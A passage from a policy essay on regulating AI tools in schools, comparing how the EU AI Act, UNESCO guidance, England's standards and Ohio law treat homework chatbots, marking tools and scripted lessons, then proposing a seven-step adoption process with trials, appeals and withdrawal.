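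Amendments to the EU AI Act now allow schools and suppliers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check any AI system for bias, where this is strictly necessary and they follow safeguards such as limiting who can see the data. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to suppliers of high-risk systems. Using it is optional, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

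### The scripted lesson

Holmes and colleagues' questions about the teaching method and the teacher's role apply directly to the scripted lesson. Raffaghelli and colleagues explain what is wrong with it: the teacher has to answer for a lesson she has no authority to change. Neither group can compel the chain of schools to act.

In England, the Department for Education allows teachers to extend a student's time limit if they record a reason, and expects some products to need a teacher's approval before they show full solutions. Its standards have no clause about a teacher's right to change what a product teaches, so a supplier could meet all of them and still sell scripted lessons that teachers have no right to change.

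The AI Act does not list writing and delivering lessons as a high-risk use of AI. Software that also records how closely each teacher follows a scripted lesson and rates her on it would be high-risk, because the Act's employment rules treat monitoring and evaluating workers that way. The Act also lets countries and collective agreements protect workers more strongly, so a union contract that lets teachers overrule AI is the most likely way to stop AI-scripted lessons.

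A ban on scripts would go too far. Children at the Bridge schools in Kenya learned more with scripted lessons than similar children did elsewhere. A better rule would let teachers depart from the script and ask them to note why, so that the school chain finds out which lessons don't work.

### The results side by side

| Framework or law | Force | Homework chatbot | Marking tool | Scripted lesson |
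|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community-wide draft (2022) | None | Question about the purpose of the work | Question about bias | Question about the teacher's role |
| UNESCO guidance (2023) | Advice to governments | Advice to protect independent reasoning | Advice to test for bias | Advice to protect teachers' role |
| Situated framework (2026) | None | No clause | No clause | No clause, but a diagnosis |
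| England's product standards | Expectations of suppliers | No full answers by default, in school products only | Testing with diverse users, alongside equality law | No clause |
| EU AI Act | Law, with fines | A machine-readable mark on the text | Duties on bias, accuracy and oversight, from December 2027 | No clause, unless the software rates teachers |
| Ohio's requirement (2026) | Law, but only to have a policy | Up to the district | Up to the district | Up to the district |

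### The missing proof of learning

Most of these documents cover fairness, privacy and human oversight, but hardly any cover proof that students learn. England comes closest, because suppliers need evidence for their claims, but a supplier that claims only to save teachers time needs no evidence about learning. The department also expects suppliers of products for students to publish a plan for measuring effects on children's development. This is promising, though a school can't yet tell how many suppliers have done it.

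The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, but it has no clause for detecting whether students learn less because their teacher has stopped reading their essays. That could happen even with a marking tool that is accurate, unbiased and well supervised.

Legislators have a partial excuse, because the same product can help or harm students. *Friend or foe?* (2026), a report from the European Commission's education department, concludes that students gain when they use generative AI to extend their own thinking and lose when they accept its answers uncritically. The report says that PISA 2025 confirms this, but PISA can't establish causation, so the experiments are better evidence. A law on products can't control whether a student thinks, but it could require anyone selling a "tutor" to report how its users did on an unaided test.

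The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 sets a precedent in the United States by requiring schools that spend federal school-improvement money to choose programmes with at least one sound study showing a significant effect on students' results. Holmes and colleagues suggest a milder measure, a label like the list of ingredients on food or side effects on medicine. For an AI tutor, a useful label would give the age of the students in its trials, their results on an unaided test, and the groups for whom it works less well.

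### Objections to rules

Critics say that rules are too slow for this technology, and the AI Act supports their case. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2021 as the date of the original proposal and 2028 as the expected date of full effect. A student who was 12 when ChatGPT appeared will be 17 when the rules on marking begin. According to the amending law, the delay is partly due to late technical standards, which suppliers need in order to know how to comply.

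The Act has held up better than its timetable, though, because it lists uses of AI instead of types of software. The evaluation of students was on the list before ChatGPT existed, and that entry covers marking by chatbot without any change. Guidance changes faster than law. England's department published its standards in January 2025 and added four sections a year later. A school can make guidance binding on a supplier immediately by copying the clauses it wants into the contract.

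A second complaint is that small schools can't manage what the rules require. Raffaghelli and colleagues found that EU rules gave Italian schools legal duties they lacked the capacity to meet. The amending law softened one of these duties. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures to support their learning. This makes compliance easier for small schools, but the other safeguards depend on staff who can tell when AI is wrong.

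Exempting small schools would leave their students less protected from the same software. It makes more sense for these schools to share the work of checking tools. Ten schools can examine a supplier's evidence and run a trial together, so that each only has to decide whether the tool suits its own students. Most of the Act's duties fall on suppliers, and under the draft guidelines few of the tools in a small school would count as high-risk.

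The most serious objection to strict rules is that they lead people to hide their AI use. Most British teachers already use AI, and if a school demands a form for every worksheet, teachers will soon use personal accounts without telling anyone. Some may paste in students' names and work, which is worse than anything the form was meant to prevent. Students can also switch to other chatbots, as they can when a tutoring chatbot is strict.

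Schools can reduce this risk by regulating what staff do with AI and leaving most choices of tool to them. A teacher who writes a quiz with a chatbot should only have to check the quiz and enter no information about students. The full procedure should apply when AI marks work that counts, teaches students directly, or recommends something about a particular student. The school should also promise not to punish staff who report an unapproved use, because it can't assess risks it doesn't know about.

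Holmes also reports that some researchers worry frameworks lead to "ethics washing", in which an organisation adopts principles for show. A parent or governor can test for this by asking which tools the school has refused or withdrawn. Holmes adds that refusing a tool has an ethical downside too, because students may lose a real benefit. A school should therefore record its reasons for refusing a tool as carefully as its reasons for adopting one.

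### A sequence for one school

The steps below suit a tool that the school itself introduces. A school can finish them in about two terms, with most of that time spent on the trial.

1. Purpose. The member of staff who wants the tool writes one sentence about what students will be able to do, or which work teachers will stop doing. It should be specific enough for the school to tell later whether it happened. If the aim is to save time, the sentence should say what will happen to the time.

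2. Evidence. The school asks the supplier for its risk assessment, its results on an unaided test and its results for different groups of students. A supplier with no evidence on learning can still go forward to a small trial, but not to a contract for the whole school.

3. Trial. A few classes use the tool and similar classes don't, with the checks for effectiveness and bias already described.

4. Approval by a named person. This should be a senior member of staff who did not propose the tool, and parents should know who it is. The approval lists the version, the permitted uses and an end date, such as "comments on practice essays, not grades, until July". It should also state whether teachers may change what the tool produces. If they may not, the named person has to justify that in writing.

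5. Monitoring. Once a term, somebody reports how many students use the tool, how they do without it, how often teachers overrule it and what complaints have come in. A change of model means repeating the bias check.

6. Appeal. Any student can ask a teacher to make the decision again without seeing the AI's answer, and doesn't have to prove a mistake first. This is affordable. Of 1,000 essays, the marking tool marks 60 too low. If a quarter of those students appeal, and 15 others do so wrongly, a teacher re-marks 30 essays, which takes five hours at ten minutes each. Students who are new to the language may be the least likely to appeal, so the teacher should also re-mark some of their essays at random.

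7. Withdrawal. The contract should let the school leave without a penalty if the tool fails its checks or the supplier changes the model without notice, and should require the supplier to delete students' data. The school also needs staff who can take the work back the following week, which is a practical reason to keep teachers marking some essays by hand.

Withdrawing an AI tool is harder after a large launch. South Korea introduced AI textbooks nationally in 2025, with compulsory training for teachers. That August, after publishers had spent heavily on the textbooks, parliament reclassified them as supplementary material, which schools are free not to use.

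The marking tool would probably fail at the trial, when the school broke down its errors by group. The scripted lesson would be hard to approve, because a senior colleague would have to sign a statement that teachers may not change it. The homework chatbot would never go through these steps, because students don't ask permission to use one. The school therefore has to put its own homework through them, by stating what each assignment is meant to teach and checking with a short unaided quiz whether students are learning it.
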